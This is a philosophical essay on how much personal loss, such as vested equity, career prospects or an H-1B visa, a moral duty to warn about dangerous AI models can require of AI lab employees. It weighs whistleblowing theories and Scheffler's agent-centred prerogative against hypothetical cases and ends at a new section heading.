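# How much personal sacrifice a duty to warn can require of AI lab employees

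## What an AI lab employee may have to give up in order to warn

A duty to warn is a moral duty to tell people about a serious danger if they are at risk or could do something about it. A hiker who has just crossed a rotten footbridge and meets a family heading for it has that duty, and can fulfill it in a few seconds. Employees of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often called AI labs, may have to sacrifice far more. Some hold company shares worth millions of dollars. Most work in a field with few employers, and some may be allowed to stay in the country only while they keep their jobs. How much of this loss morality can require them to accept depends partly on ethics, but also on how companies write their contracts and how the industry treats people who speak up.

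Lawyers use "duty to warn" more narrowly, for cases where a court can hold someone liable for keeping silent, such as when a therapist's client has threatened a particular person. An employee can have a moral duty to warn even where no law obliges her to speak, and even where she has signed a contract that forbids it.

### What insiders can see

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff test what the model can do, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and the company bases its release decision partly on the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers run these tests and watch for new risks. There are also few outside checks on whether companies follow their published safety policies,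 because the policies are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists.

Staff also work with models that nobody outside the company has used. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what outsiders would need to know to judge whether this internal use is safe. This includes how far the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones, whether the models run for seconds or days without human steering, what share of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it. An engineer on the training team may know several of the answers from ordinary work. California and the European Union both have rules that touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither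 specifies which facts about it a developer should disclose.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies' internal use of AI models matters even when their released products are safe. According to the paper, companies use their most capable internal models to speed up the research behind the next ones, so choices that no outsider can examine shape what the public gets later.

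Insiders have expertise as well as access, and a test result can mean little to someone who does not know how the test works. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that the people who helped to create a model are often the only ones with both the information and the expertise to identify its risks. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar case in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and that the public could not count on all of them to share it. The signatories had an interest in the matter, since they were asking for protection for people like themselves, but they had also worked at companies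 that held this information.

A worried employee can still be wrong, because a large company divides its work. Someone who sees an alarming result may never see the later test that showed it was a false alarm, or may not know what the board has already told a regulator.

### Ways to warn

A warning from inside an organisation is usually called whistleblowing, though writers define the term differently. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, defines a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing at work and reports it to end a harmful policy, whether to someone inside the organisation, to the supervisory authorities or to the public through the media. The textbook definition in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* covers only reports to a party whom the member "is not authorized to contact", so it excludes an engineer who uses her company's own safety hotline, whom Boot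 would count as a whistleblower. Both definitions also require wrongdoing, which fits AI awkwardly because a model can be dangerous before anyone has broken a rule. A broader definition suits the subject better, in which whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger within an organisation, by a current or former member, to someone who may be able to act.

Reporting a danger internally, to a manager, a safety team or the board, exposes an employee least, but it leaves the decision with the people who may have caused the problem. California's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires large developers to provide a process through which certain employees can report a catastrophic danger anonymously and then receive monthly updates.

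Reporting to a regulator lets someone outside the company decide what to do without making the matter public. *SB 53*, the California law that created the internal process, bars developers from punishing certain employees who take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of the law's own requirements, but only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation.

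An employee can also send an anonymous tip to an official, a journalist or an outside safety organisation. Anonymity reduces the risk to the employee, but it also makes the warning less useful, since the recipient may have no way to ask follow-up questions or judge whether the source was in a position to know. It is also unreliable, because if only six people saw a test result, the company has few suspects to consider.

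A public statement under one's own name reaches everyone at risk, but the employee cannot take it back. Boot thinks public disclosure raises more ethical questions than any other form of disclosure, and it can reveal trade secrets or details that help an attacker. For this reason, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that employees should first try an adequate anonymous route to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent body if the company offers one, but holds that they should stay free to go to the public if there is no such route.

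Some employees resign and say why, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Resigning gives their statements weight because they have visibly given something up, but they can no longer see what the company does next. A resignation also warns nobody unless the employee explains it.

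These forms of warning differ so much in the sacrifice they involve that no single estimate covers them all. If a confidential report to a regulator would work, a duty to warn requires no more than that. In that case, an employee who keeps quiet because a press conference would ruin her is making a mistake, since she could report confidentially instead.

### Duty, cost and blame

Philosophers use "demandingness" to mean how much a person loses by complying with a duty. Returning a lost wallet is undemanding for most people, but quite demanding for someone who needs the cash inside for this month's rent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains, only losses to the person under the duty count towards its demandingness. The harm that a dangerous model might do to strangers is a reason for the duty to warn, but it doesn't make the duty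 more demanding. Benefits that the person gives up do count as losses. If someone can make some money only by lying, the duty not to lie requires them to forgo that money. So an employee who gives up shares she could have kept has borne a cost, even if the shares were a windfall.

A pro tanto duty has real weight but can be outweighed. The idea goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who used the phrase "prima facie duty" but admitted that it was unfortunate, because it suggests a duty that vanishes on closer inspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross regarded these considerations as objective features of a situation that the agent has to weigh against one another. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023), you have promised to meet a friend for lunch when your mother calls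 to say she has had an accident and needs you to drive her to hospital. You should drive her, even though your promise gave you a real duty to meet your friend.

The duty to warn is plausibly pro tanto as well. But in the lunch example, the duty to help an injured mother outweighs another duty, whereas an employee who stays silent to protect her shares is weighing a duty against her own interest. Whether self-interest can also outweigh a duty is much harder to settle, and much of the philosophy of demandingness is about this question.

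An act is supererogatory if it is morally good but beyond what duty requires, like spending one's holiday repainting an elderly neighbour's house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) gives the graver example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others. Boot asks whether whistleblowing is also supererogatory, given that organisations often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers and that some go to prison. Praise for whistleblowers as heroes is only weak evidence that whistleblowing goes beyond duty, because people also praise those who merely do their duty when it takes courage, as *Supererogation* notes.

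An excuse removes or reduces blame for an act without making the act right. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, mentions a parent under emotional strain who yells at a child. The parent acted wrongly, and the child has grounds to complain, but we blame the parent less than we would blame someone who yelled for fun. On Kelly's view, excuses come in degrees, so a person can be partly to blame.

An employee who kept quiet for fear of losing everything might therefore defend herself in two ways. She might say that she had no duty to speak when she stood to lose so much, so she did nothing wrong. Or she might admit she did wrong and ask for understanding. The line between these defences is disputed. Bruno argues in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* that ignorance, duress and compulsion, the standard examples of excuses, can directly affect whether an act was permissible. If that is right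 about duress, a severe enough threat from an employer may make silence permissible rather than just less blameworthy.

### Equity, career and visa

An employee who warns may lose equity, either because the company withholds it or because the shares lose value once the danger is public. They may also lose their job, and then their career if other companies in a small industry won't hire someone known for speaking out. If their visa depends on the employer, losing the job can mean losing the right to stay in the country.

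Equity is pay in the form of an ownership share in the company, or a contractual claim that rises and falls with the company's value. The company promises it at the start and hands it over gradually, on a schedule known as vesting. Suppose a company promises an engineer 4,800 shares over four years, but she receives none until the end of the first year. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. After a full year she owns 1,200 shares, and she then gains 100 a month. If she resigns at the end of the second year, she keeps 2,400 and forfeits the other 2,400.

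An employee owns her vested shares, but shares in a private company have no open market, so she may have to wait to sell them until the company permits a sale or lists on a stock exchange. Her contracts may also give the company some control over vested shares. Such control made it costly for Daniel Kokotajlo to refuse to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024.

### Ana, Ben and Chen

Suppose three colleagues at an AI company see the same credible evidence. A test has shown that the company's new model poses a serious danger to the public, managers have hidden the result, and the company is about to release the model. Employees have reported the problem internally, the warning that requires the least sacrifice, but managers have ignored them. The colleagues could still go to a regulator, send an anonymous tip, make a public statement, or resign and explain why.

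Bullock and Arnold describe a similar company that learns its model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards its own staff consider easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Writing before California passed SB 53, they judged it highly uncertain whether such a company would be breaking the law. Ana, Ben and Chen cannot assume that the law is on their side.

Ana is a citizen and a senior researcher with $20 million in vested equity. She could lose 95 percent of it and still have $1 million.

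Ben, also a citizen, joined four months ago. He has modest savings and no vested equity, so the company can take little from him except his salary and career prospects. But he needs the salary, and he has not yet built the kind of reputation that might help Ana through a few bad years.

Chen is an engineer on an H-1B, a temporary US work visa for skilled workers that depends on an employer's sponsorship. He has $600,000 in vested equity and a pending application for a green card, which would let him live in the country permanently. His wife's and child's visas depend on his. His equity is worth 3 percent of what Ana stands to lose, but hardly anyone would say that he would sacrifice less by warning. His family would bear part of the sacrifice, and he has duties to them that people don't have to their investments.

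Three colleagues with the same evidence face very different sacrifices, which may seem unfair. *Differential Demands*, a philosophical paper on this kind of inequality, argues that even common-sense morality makes a person's obligations depend on contingent matters such as her resources, her relationships, her knowledge and whether other people do their part. It uses the term "sacrifice hazard" for a situation in which morality calls for a huge sacrifice that the person did not foresee. All three colleagues are in this situation. Since they know the same things, any difference in their obligations must come from something other than their knowledge.

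The question of whether personal losses can cancel the duty to warn is most pressing in Chen's case. If his likely losses are great enough to cancel it, his silence is permissible, and the people the model later harms have no complaint against him in particular. Otherwise, his silence is wrong, and he can claim at most an excuse.

It is unclear whether Ana's large stake weakens her duty to warn, strengthens it, or does neither. Twenty million dollars is a great deal to require anyone to give up, which might weaken the duty. But the money comes from the company creating the danger, and it leaves her far better able than Ben or Chen to live without a salary, which might strengthen it.

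Ana's stake may also make her a poor judge of the evidence. The example stipulates that the evidence is credible, but a real employee has to decide that for herself, and Ana would be much better off if the buried test turned out to be flawed. If that biases her reading of the test, she may sincerely conclude that she has nothing to warn anyone about, and so never ask how much she ought to give up.

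## Why an employee might owe a warning, and what each reason says about cost

How much Ana, Ben and Chen must give up depends partly on why they owe a warning. The hiker who meets a family near a rotten footbridge should warn them because doing so is easy and may save their lives. Suppose the hiker is also the carpenter who built the bridge with bad timber. He then has a further reason to speak, and he could hardly justify staying silent to protect his next contract. Philosophers disagree about whether an employee is more like the hiker or the carpenter, and the answer affects how much she must be willing to lose.

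### Preventing harm

The most familiar argument starts from a duty to prevent serious harm to others when one can. An employee who knows that a product is dangerous may be able to prevent harm by disclosing this. She also owes her employer some loyalty, but people's safety matters more, so she should disclose the danger unless her own losses or something else outweigh the duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists accept that employees owe loyalty, while others regard employment as a plain exchange of labor for money. If employees don't owe loyalty, she has less to weigh against disclosure.

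Richard De George, an American business ethicist, turned this argument into five conditions that later writers treat as the standard account. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes a version addressed to engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
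3. having got nowhere with their immediate superiors, they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board.

They have an obligation to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

This version leaves out what the employee stands to lose. Ethics Sage's *when should you blow the whistle* summarises another version, which includes it in the fifth condition. The employee must reasonably believe that going public will bring about the necessary change and is worth the risk to herself. Ethics Sage lists all five as conditions for permissible whistleblowing, but a risk to oneself is a strange reason to forbid something. The clause makes better sense as a limit on when she is obliged to blow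 the whistle.

The clause doesn't limit how much an employee might have to lose. She must weigh her losses against what she could achieve, so Chen might have to risk his visa if a warning would almost certainly stop the release, but not if it would probably change nothing. De George doesn't say how much good would justify a given loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects his view to a more general rule that people need not make huge personal sacrifices for others, even when important interests are at stake. On that reading, an employee can refuse to make large sacrifices, because a warning that required them would go beyond her duty.

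The third condition can also cause problems, because internal channels take time. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) describes Jeff Morris, who found that financial planners at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia were knowingly giving customers harmful advice. He spent five years pressing the bank and the regulator to act before he went to the media. Ana, Ben and Chen may have only days before their company releases its model. An employee should presumably try the board if she can reach it in time, but requiring her to wait for an answer until after the release would defeat the purpose of the warning.

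Some employees also face more danger than others when they use those channels. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, objects that theories of whistleblowing are built around a single typical whistleblower, even though a person's status in society and at work affects how harshly an employer reacts. She proposes a sliding scale on which people less exposed to reprisals have a stronger duty to report. De George's risk clause already allows for some of this, since the same disclosure can be a reasonable risk for Ana but not for Chen. But Kenyon is right that the danger may begin earlier than his theory assumes. If Chen's manager can fire him after an internal complaint, Chen risks his visa before he contacts anyone outside the company.

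### Complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis argues that the harm account describes real whistleblowers poorly. His alternative starts from the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. Whistleblowers, he writes in a passage that the Oxford University Press textbook quotes, "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", which makes them more like the carpenter than the hiker.

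Davis raises three objections to the harm account and calls them the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. The first is that a duty to prevent harm normally binds people only when the sacrifice is modest, while whistleblowers often suffer badly for doing what they believe they must. The second is that some whistleblowers reveal wrongs when no harm is left to prevent. The third is that whistleblowers seldom succeed, so few could meet De George's fifth condition.

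Davis tests his theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, a rocket engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. Boisjoly then testified to a presidential commission about how his company approved the launch. His testimony could not save the crew, so Davis thinks any duty to give it must have come from something other than the chance to save them.

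Kline (2006) replies in *On complicity theory* that these paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard account or misreadings of cases such as Challenger. The second paradox looks weak in Boisjoly's case, because other crews were going to fly on later shuttles. The paradox of burden is harder to dismiss. If whistleblowers who lose their careers are right to think they had a duty, a theory that cancels the duty when the loss is large is incomplete.

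On Davis's account, an employee must disclose what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, believes the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and believes her work will contribute to that wrong unless she makes it public. Kenyon's summary of a later statement of the theory adds that these beliefs must be justified and true.

None of these conditions concerns the employee's losses or her chance of success. That makes sense if the duty is to stop taking part in a wrong, because we expect people to do that even when they lose a lot by it. A driver who discovers that he has been delivering stolen medicine must stop even if he needs the wages. So Davis's account seems to give an employee much less freedom to refuse than De George's does.

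But it may also give her an easier way out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Davis limits whistleblowing to people who are still inside the organisation. If Ana resigned without a word, she would apparently escape the duty and might keep her $20 million in vested equity, while the public would learn nothing. Davis's defenders could reply that a model Ana helped to train remains dangerous after she leaves, so her work still contributes to the wrong. That seems morally right to me, but accepting it means dropping the limit to current insiders.

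Kline's main criticism of the theory supports the same conclusion. Governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even though disclosures can damage a company's reputation, destroy jobs and lower its share price. Kline thinks complicity cannot explain this. People accept those losses to get the harm stopped, and they have little reason to accept them just so that an employee can have a clear conscience. Even if preventing harm is the reason anyone should warn, complicity may still explain why a particular employee has to sacrifice more than others.

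### Contributors and bystanders

Suppose a cyclist accidentally knocks a stranger into a canal, and a man walking his dog sees it happen. Either could pull the stranger out, but would badly injure a shoulder doing so. Many people would think that the cyclist has to accept the injury but the dog walker may refuse it.

The usual explanation is that someone has to bear a loss, and it matters where the loss came from. If the dog walker refuses, the stranger bears a loss that the dog walker had no part in, whereas if the cyclist refuses, the stranger bears a loss that the cyclist's ride caused. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland defend a view of this kind in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), which asks how much more the affluent owe the poor if they have contributed to poverty than if they have merely failed to relieve it.

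Suppose an engineer and an accountant at an AI company learn about the same hidden test. The engineer trained the model, and the accountant overheard two managers talking about the result. On De George's account, the accountant probably has no obligation to go public, because she has only hearsay and the engineer has documents. That difference is in their evidence, so if someone gives the accountant a copy of the test report, and both women would lose the same amount by disclosing it, they have the same obligation on the harm account.

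The engineer is also a contributor, because her work produced the danger, while the accountant is a bystander. It therefore takes a larger personal loss to excuse the engineer's silence than the accountant's. If she had no idea the model would turn out this way, she isn't to blame for training it, but she still has the stronger duty to warn. Similarly, a baker who learns that there was glass in this morning's flour is innocent, but he has to do more than a passer-by to reach the people who bought his bread.

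Still, the accountant isn't quite a bystander, because she is paid to help keep the company running. But that alone doesn't make her a full contributor, or the cleaners would have the same duty as the chief scientist. *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) argues that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract an unjust practice, and that their responsibility varies with how they contribute to it. The paper is about political corruption, but the point applies just as well to a company.

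Job titles are a poor guide to how much each person contributed. If the accountant is preparing a document that will tell investors the model passed its safety tests, she is contributing to the concealment, while the engineer may have had nothing to do with it. Ben, who joined four months ago, may have contributed to neither the model nor the concealment, in which case he bears little more responsibility than an outsider who happened to find the evidence.

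The distinction also implies only that the engineer must bear more than the accountant, not how much she must bear. If morality requires very little of bystanders, it could require several times as much of her without requiring her to lose her home.

### A duty of the organisation

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola doubt that a lone employee has a duty to blow the whistle in protest. They accept that doing so can be praiseworthy, but they think whistleblowing is a duty only when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability.

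The argument assumes that people who hold a position in an institution must answer for how they use its powers. An institution can correct its mistakes only if its members bring them to light, so reporting them is part of each member's job. *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), a survey article by Ceva and Bocchiola, contrasts this ordinary practice with the extraordinary act of an individual who accuses the organisation out of conscience, and suggests that a full assessment needs both. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, a later chapter by Bocchiola and Ceva, gives an institution's members the primary responsibility for overseeing it.

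An ordinary part of a job should not ruin the person who does it. A hospital that requires nurses to report medication errors and then fires those who do has broken its side of the arrangement. So on this account the organisation ought to make reporting safe, and if it hasn't, an employee seems free to refuse most of the personal sacrifice. Ceva and Bocchiola's view would then excuse Ana, Ben and Chen from a duty to go public, since their managers have already ignored the internal reports and a public statement would be individual dissent.

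This result is awkward because employees would have the weakest duty to warn at the companies that handle warnings worst. The account works better as a description of what AI companies owe their staff than as a limit on what the staff owe everyone else. Strangers who might die in a cyberattack never agreed to depend on the company's reporting system. *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* objects to a closely related theory for a different reason, arguing that whistleblowing should be a last resort rather than a common way of holding people to account.

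### Professional codes

An employee might also owe a warning because of her profession. The public has to rely on people who understand computer systems, much as it relies on doctors, and in return those people accept responsibilities beyond their contracts.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, last revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code obliges computing professionals to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing to reduce the risk, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The code also says that professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because misguided reports can themselves do harm.

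The ACM code makes no exception for someone who would lose her job or her savings. Its closest passage requires a professional who breaks an unethical rule to consider the consequences and accept responsibility. If anything, that suggests she should expect to bear such losses. But the code has limited force, because many AI researchers don't belong to the ACM and they need no licence that a professional body could take away.

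Mathieu Bouville thinks this neglect of personal sacrifice is typical. In *Whistle-blowing and morality* (2007), he complains that professional codes impose many duties without acknowledging that professionals are individuals with their own interests. He compares a code that makes whistleblowing mandatory to a general who sends soldiers to their deaths and suffers nothing himself. He makes the same complaint about De George, whose line between permissible and mandatory whistleblowing he says does not depend on the employee. That description fits the version of De George's conditions that Lee quotes, but not the version with the risk clause.

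Ethics teaching can be more forgiving than ethics codes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a class in which students considered what to do if an employer asked for work they fundamentally disagreed with. The teachers told them that they might object first, but that then complying would be "an entirely reasonable decision to make as an individual". They also acknowledged that a threat of dismissal might be enough to silence someone with a mortgage or a family. But this advice was about refusing work, and someone can quietly refuse to work on a dangerous model without warning anyone about it.

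### Duty and heroism

Boot identifies two obstacles to arguing that whistleblowing is obligatory. Disclosure may wrong the employer, for example by breaking a promise of confidentiality, and so need a justification before it is even permissible. It may also be so dangerous for the employee that it goes beyond duty. He says this danger might make one hesitate "at first glance" to call whistleblowing obligatory. That is only a presumption against obligation, and it is weaker where the employee can report safely. A large harm to the public can justify disclosure despite the wrong to the employer, without showing that the employee must accept the danger.

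Bouville thinks that most writers contradict themselves about whistleblowing. They want more people to do it, so they call it a moral obligation, but they also call whistleblowers heroes. A hero does more than duty requires, so whistleblowing cannot be both mandatory and heroic.

Bouville is right if heroism means exceeding one's duty, but people also call a firefighter heroic for entering a burning building even though that is her job. Even by his definition, there is a contradiction only if the same act is called both mandatory and heroic. An anonymous report to a regulator might be Ana's duty, while a public statement that gets Chen's family deported would be heroic.

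In another, more uncomfortable argument, Bouville asks readers to imagine selling their house and everything else they own and sending the money to people who are starving. He claims that this would save more lives than any whistleblower has, and that anyone could do it, yet nobody does. He concludes that we are in no position to tell employees they must make great personal sacrifices to save lives.

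People's failure to do something doesn't prove that they have no duty to do it, but the argument is right that it can be hypocritical to demand that a stranger give up $20 million when we wouldn't do it ourselves. The comparison works best for the accountant, because most people who read about a famine did not cause it, whereas the engineer trained the model that endangers people. If she has to bear more than a bystander, our own reluctance to give everything away is little evidence of how much she owes.

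Bouville also accuses people of inventing duties to protect their interests. An employee who doesn't want to lose her career says she has an obligation to her family, because that sounds better. He would rather she called it a decision and took responsibility for it. This warning is fair to Ana, whose family could live comfortably on a twentieth of her money, but less fair to Chen, who has duties to his wife and child whether or not they give him a convenient reason to keep quiet.

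### Dangers that break no law

Most of these theories grew out of cases like bribery, fraud and defective cars, in which a company had already done something wrong or its product was plainly dangerous. An AI model may have only some chance of causing a disaster. That risk can still be terrible, since a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as 100 certain deaths. But an employee then can't establish De George's first condition, that the product *will* do serious harm.

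The harm account can allow for uncertainty about whether the harm will happen if it requires evidence only that the risk is real and serious. Davis's account can too, because a company that hides a dangerous test result wrongs the people it exposes, whether or not the model later hurts anyone. In the same way, a landlord who hides a gas leak from his tenants wrongs them even if the gas never ignites.

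The law has a similar problem. US protections for contractors cover reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses a possible government-led project to build very capable AI, warns that such a danger may be hard to prove because experts disagree and the risks and their timing are hard to predict. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would be sensible for the moral duty too, though a reasonable belief in a small risk cannot require as much sacrifice as strong evidence of a large one.

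A lawful release can also be wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, and notes that this may clearly create a risk without violating any existing law. California's SB 53, passed later that year, requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so some releases of this kind would now be illegal there. Where no such law applies, a company that publicly promises to run a test and then skips it has still misled the people who relied on the promise, and its employees can be complicit in misleading them.

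The hardest case for an employee is one in which nobody has hidden anything or broken a promise. Her managers have read the same test results, taken them seriously and concluded in good faith that the model is safe enough, but she thinks they are mistaken. She can't satisfy De George's fourth condition if reasonable, impartial experts would be divided, and she can't be sure that she is complicit in a wrong just because she would have decided differently. She may still be free to warn the public, but neither account requires her to give up much to do so. The ACM code would clearly still require a report, since signs of a risk are enough, but she may have met that requirement when she told her managers.

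## How much sacrifice morality can require

Bouville doubts that employees must make great sacrifices, because hardly anyone would sell their house to feed the starving. The philosopher Peter Singer had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same fact 35 years earlier, arguing that most people in rich countries are failing in their duty. If Singer is right, an employee can't justify her silence just by pointing to how much she would lose.

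### Singer's two principles

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) wrote about refugees dying in East Bengal for lack of food, shelter and medical care, and proposed a stronger and a weaker principle. Under the stronger one, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". The weaker one covers only very bad things and lets us refuse if we would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. In his best-known example, both principles require a man walking past a shallow pond to wade in and save a drowning child, even though he will get his clothes muddy.

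If a warning would prevent many deaths, the stronger principle requires all three colleagues to give it. Ana's fortune, Ben's salary and even Chen's family life in the United States matter less than those deaths. They could refuse only if the warning would cause comparable harm, for example by teaching attackers how to use the model. Ana might have another reason to hesitate if she had promised her shares to famine relief, since losing them could also lead to deaths.

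Under the weaker principle, Chen may refuse to risk his family's removal from the country, which is plainly a morally significant loss. Ben may refuse to make a public statement if he would then be unable to pay his rent, but he can't refuse to send a safe anonymous tip just because it would take up his weekend. Ana's case is less clear. Singer thinks that new clothes bought to look well dressed meet no important need, and much of what Ana could buy with her last $19 million is like that. But the money would also free her from ever having to work again, and Singer doesn't define "morally significant" precisely enough to settle whether losing that freedom would be a morally significant loss.

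Singer favours the stronger principle, but the pond example doesn't support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he would need an example in which someone obviously has to give up something like both legs to save the child. Being certain that someone must get their clothes muddy to save a child doesn't help us much in deciding whether Chen must risk deportation.

Critics also argue that the pond differs from famine relief. The child is close by, the passer-by can see whom he is saving, and nobody else can help. Some philosophers conclude that there is a special duty to rescue people in an emergency, stronger than the general duty to do good. A warning about an AI model resembles both cases. The people at risk may be strangers on another continent, as in a famine, but only a few employees know about the danger and they have only days to act, as at the pond. Singer would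 say that neither distance nor the number of possible helpers affects the duty to help.

### The demandingness objection

Many philosophers reply that a moral theory must be wrong if it requires this much of people. According to Cullity's *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2009), they first raised this objection against act-utilitarianism, the theory that we must always do whatever produces the most happiness, and later noticed that it could be raised against other theories too. Act-utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

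Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* illustrates the objection with Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and then returned to Maryland between 13 and 19 times to rescue others. She could probably have made one more trip. If morality requires everyone to do as much good as possible, she acted wrongly by not making it, which seems an outrageous thing to say.

Singer accepts that his conclusion is demanding, but he sees this as a criticism of our ordinary standards rather than of his argument. He also considers the worry that people will ignore a moral code altogether if it is too strict. He replies that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others around them do and expect. He adds that the worry concerns only what we should require of others, not what we ought to do ourselves. A newspaper editor might decide that condemning silent engineers would do no good, but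 Ana can't infer that she may stay silent.

### Giving one's own interests extra weight

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes a compromise called an agent-centred prerogative, which permits people to give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. The permission is limited, so people can't pursue their interests regardless of the harm to others. They may still make sacrifices that the prerogative allows them to refuse, and these sacrifices are supererogatory, meaning good but not required.

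Scheffler's original wording was hard to follow, and his critic Shelly Kagan restated the idea with a multiplier, M, which Scheffler later used himself. C is what a person would lose by making a sacrifice, and G is the good it would do for others. She must make the sacrifice if G is greater than M × C, and may refuse otherwise. If M were 1, she would have to count her own interests just like anyone else's, and if it were infinite, she could always put herself first. Scheffler's view needs an M between the two.

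As an example with invented numbers, suppose we measure gains and losses in years of good life, and a public warning would do 300 years' worth of good after allowing for the chance that it fails. Giving the warning would be as bad for Ana as losing 2 years of her life, as bad for Ben as losing 3, and as bad for Chen and his family together as losing 10.

| | Loss (C) | M = 10 | M = 50 | M = 200 |
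|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | M × C = 20, must warn | M × C = 100, must warn | M × C = 400, may refuse |
| Ben | 3 | M × C = 30, must warn | M × C = 150, must warn | M × C = 600, may refuse |
| Chen | 10 | M × C = 100, must warn | M × C = 500, may refuse | M × C = 2,000, may refuse |

The facts are the same in every column, but all three must speak at one value of M and none has to at another. Scheffler doesn't specify M, though he acknowledges in a footnote that a satisfactory account would have to settle how much extra weight people may give themselves. He also calls any suggestion of mathematical precision artificial.

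The verdict also depends on whose losses go into C. Suppose 4 of Chen's 10 years are his own loss and his wife and child bear the other 6. If their losses don't count as his, C falls to 4, and we subtract the family's 6 years from the good the warning does for others, which leaves 294. When M is 50, M × C is now only 200, so Chen must warn after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that losses to people close to the agent may count as well as her own. Leaving them out would be strange, since Chen may fear deportation most for what it would do to his child.

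Perhaps no single value of M fits all our convictions. Suppose we choose M to match what people already believe about charity. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, observes that most of us don't think we have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If losing $10,000 is as bad as losing a tenth of a year of life, and the stranger would live another 40 years, M has to be at least 400 for that belief to be true. All three colleagues could then keep quiet. But with M at 400, a man could also let a child drown, though she has 70 years ahead of her, to avoid an injury as bad for him as losing three months of life, which most people would find shocking.

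The exact value of M matters less when the danger is very large. If a warning would save 1,000 people who would each live another 40 years, it would do 40,000 years of good, and Chen could refuse only if M were at least 4,000. A multiplier that large would also permit someone to let a newborn die rather than lose a week of his own life. Anyone who finds that absurd must either accept that Chen has to speak or add something to the theory.

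The multiplier might rise with the size of the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone might have to accept a headache if the benefit to others is at least five times as great, but be allowed to refuse to lose her legs or her life even if the benefit is twenty or thirty times as great. This would strengthen Chen's case for refusing more than Ana's, because Ana's loss is large in dollars but changes her life little. Scheffler leaves open whether there are some sacrifices, such as being tortured to death, that morality can never require, however many people they would save.

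He suggests an exception for obligations people take on voluntarily. Someone who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the right to favour her own interests over those of the person she promised. She may break it if that would be better for everyone, but not just because it would be better for her. So Ana may break her confidentiality agreement to warn the public, but not to sell the company's secrets. If she had publicly promised to report any danger she found, she couldn't multiply her own losses by M when deciding whether to keep that promise.

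Scheffler allows M to exceed 1 because each of us has a personal point of view, from which our own projects matter far more than they do from an impartial one. He thinks morality should take account of this fact. Kagan accepts that people favour themselves but sees no argument here that they are entitled to. Many people will nonetheless find the permission to favour themselves more plausible than any argument for or against it, and if they are right, the difficulty is deciding how far it extends.

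### Harming others for gain

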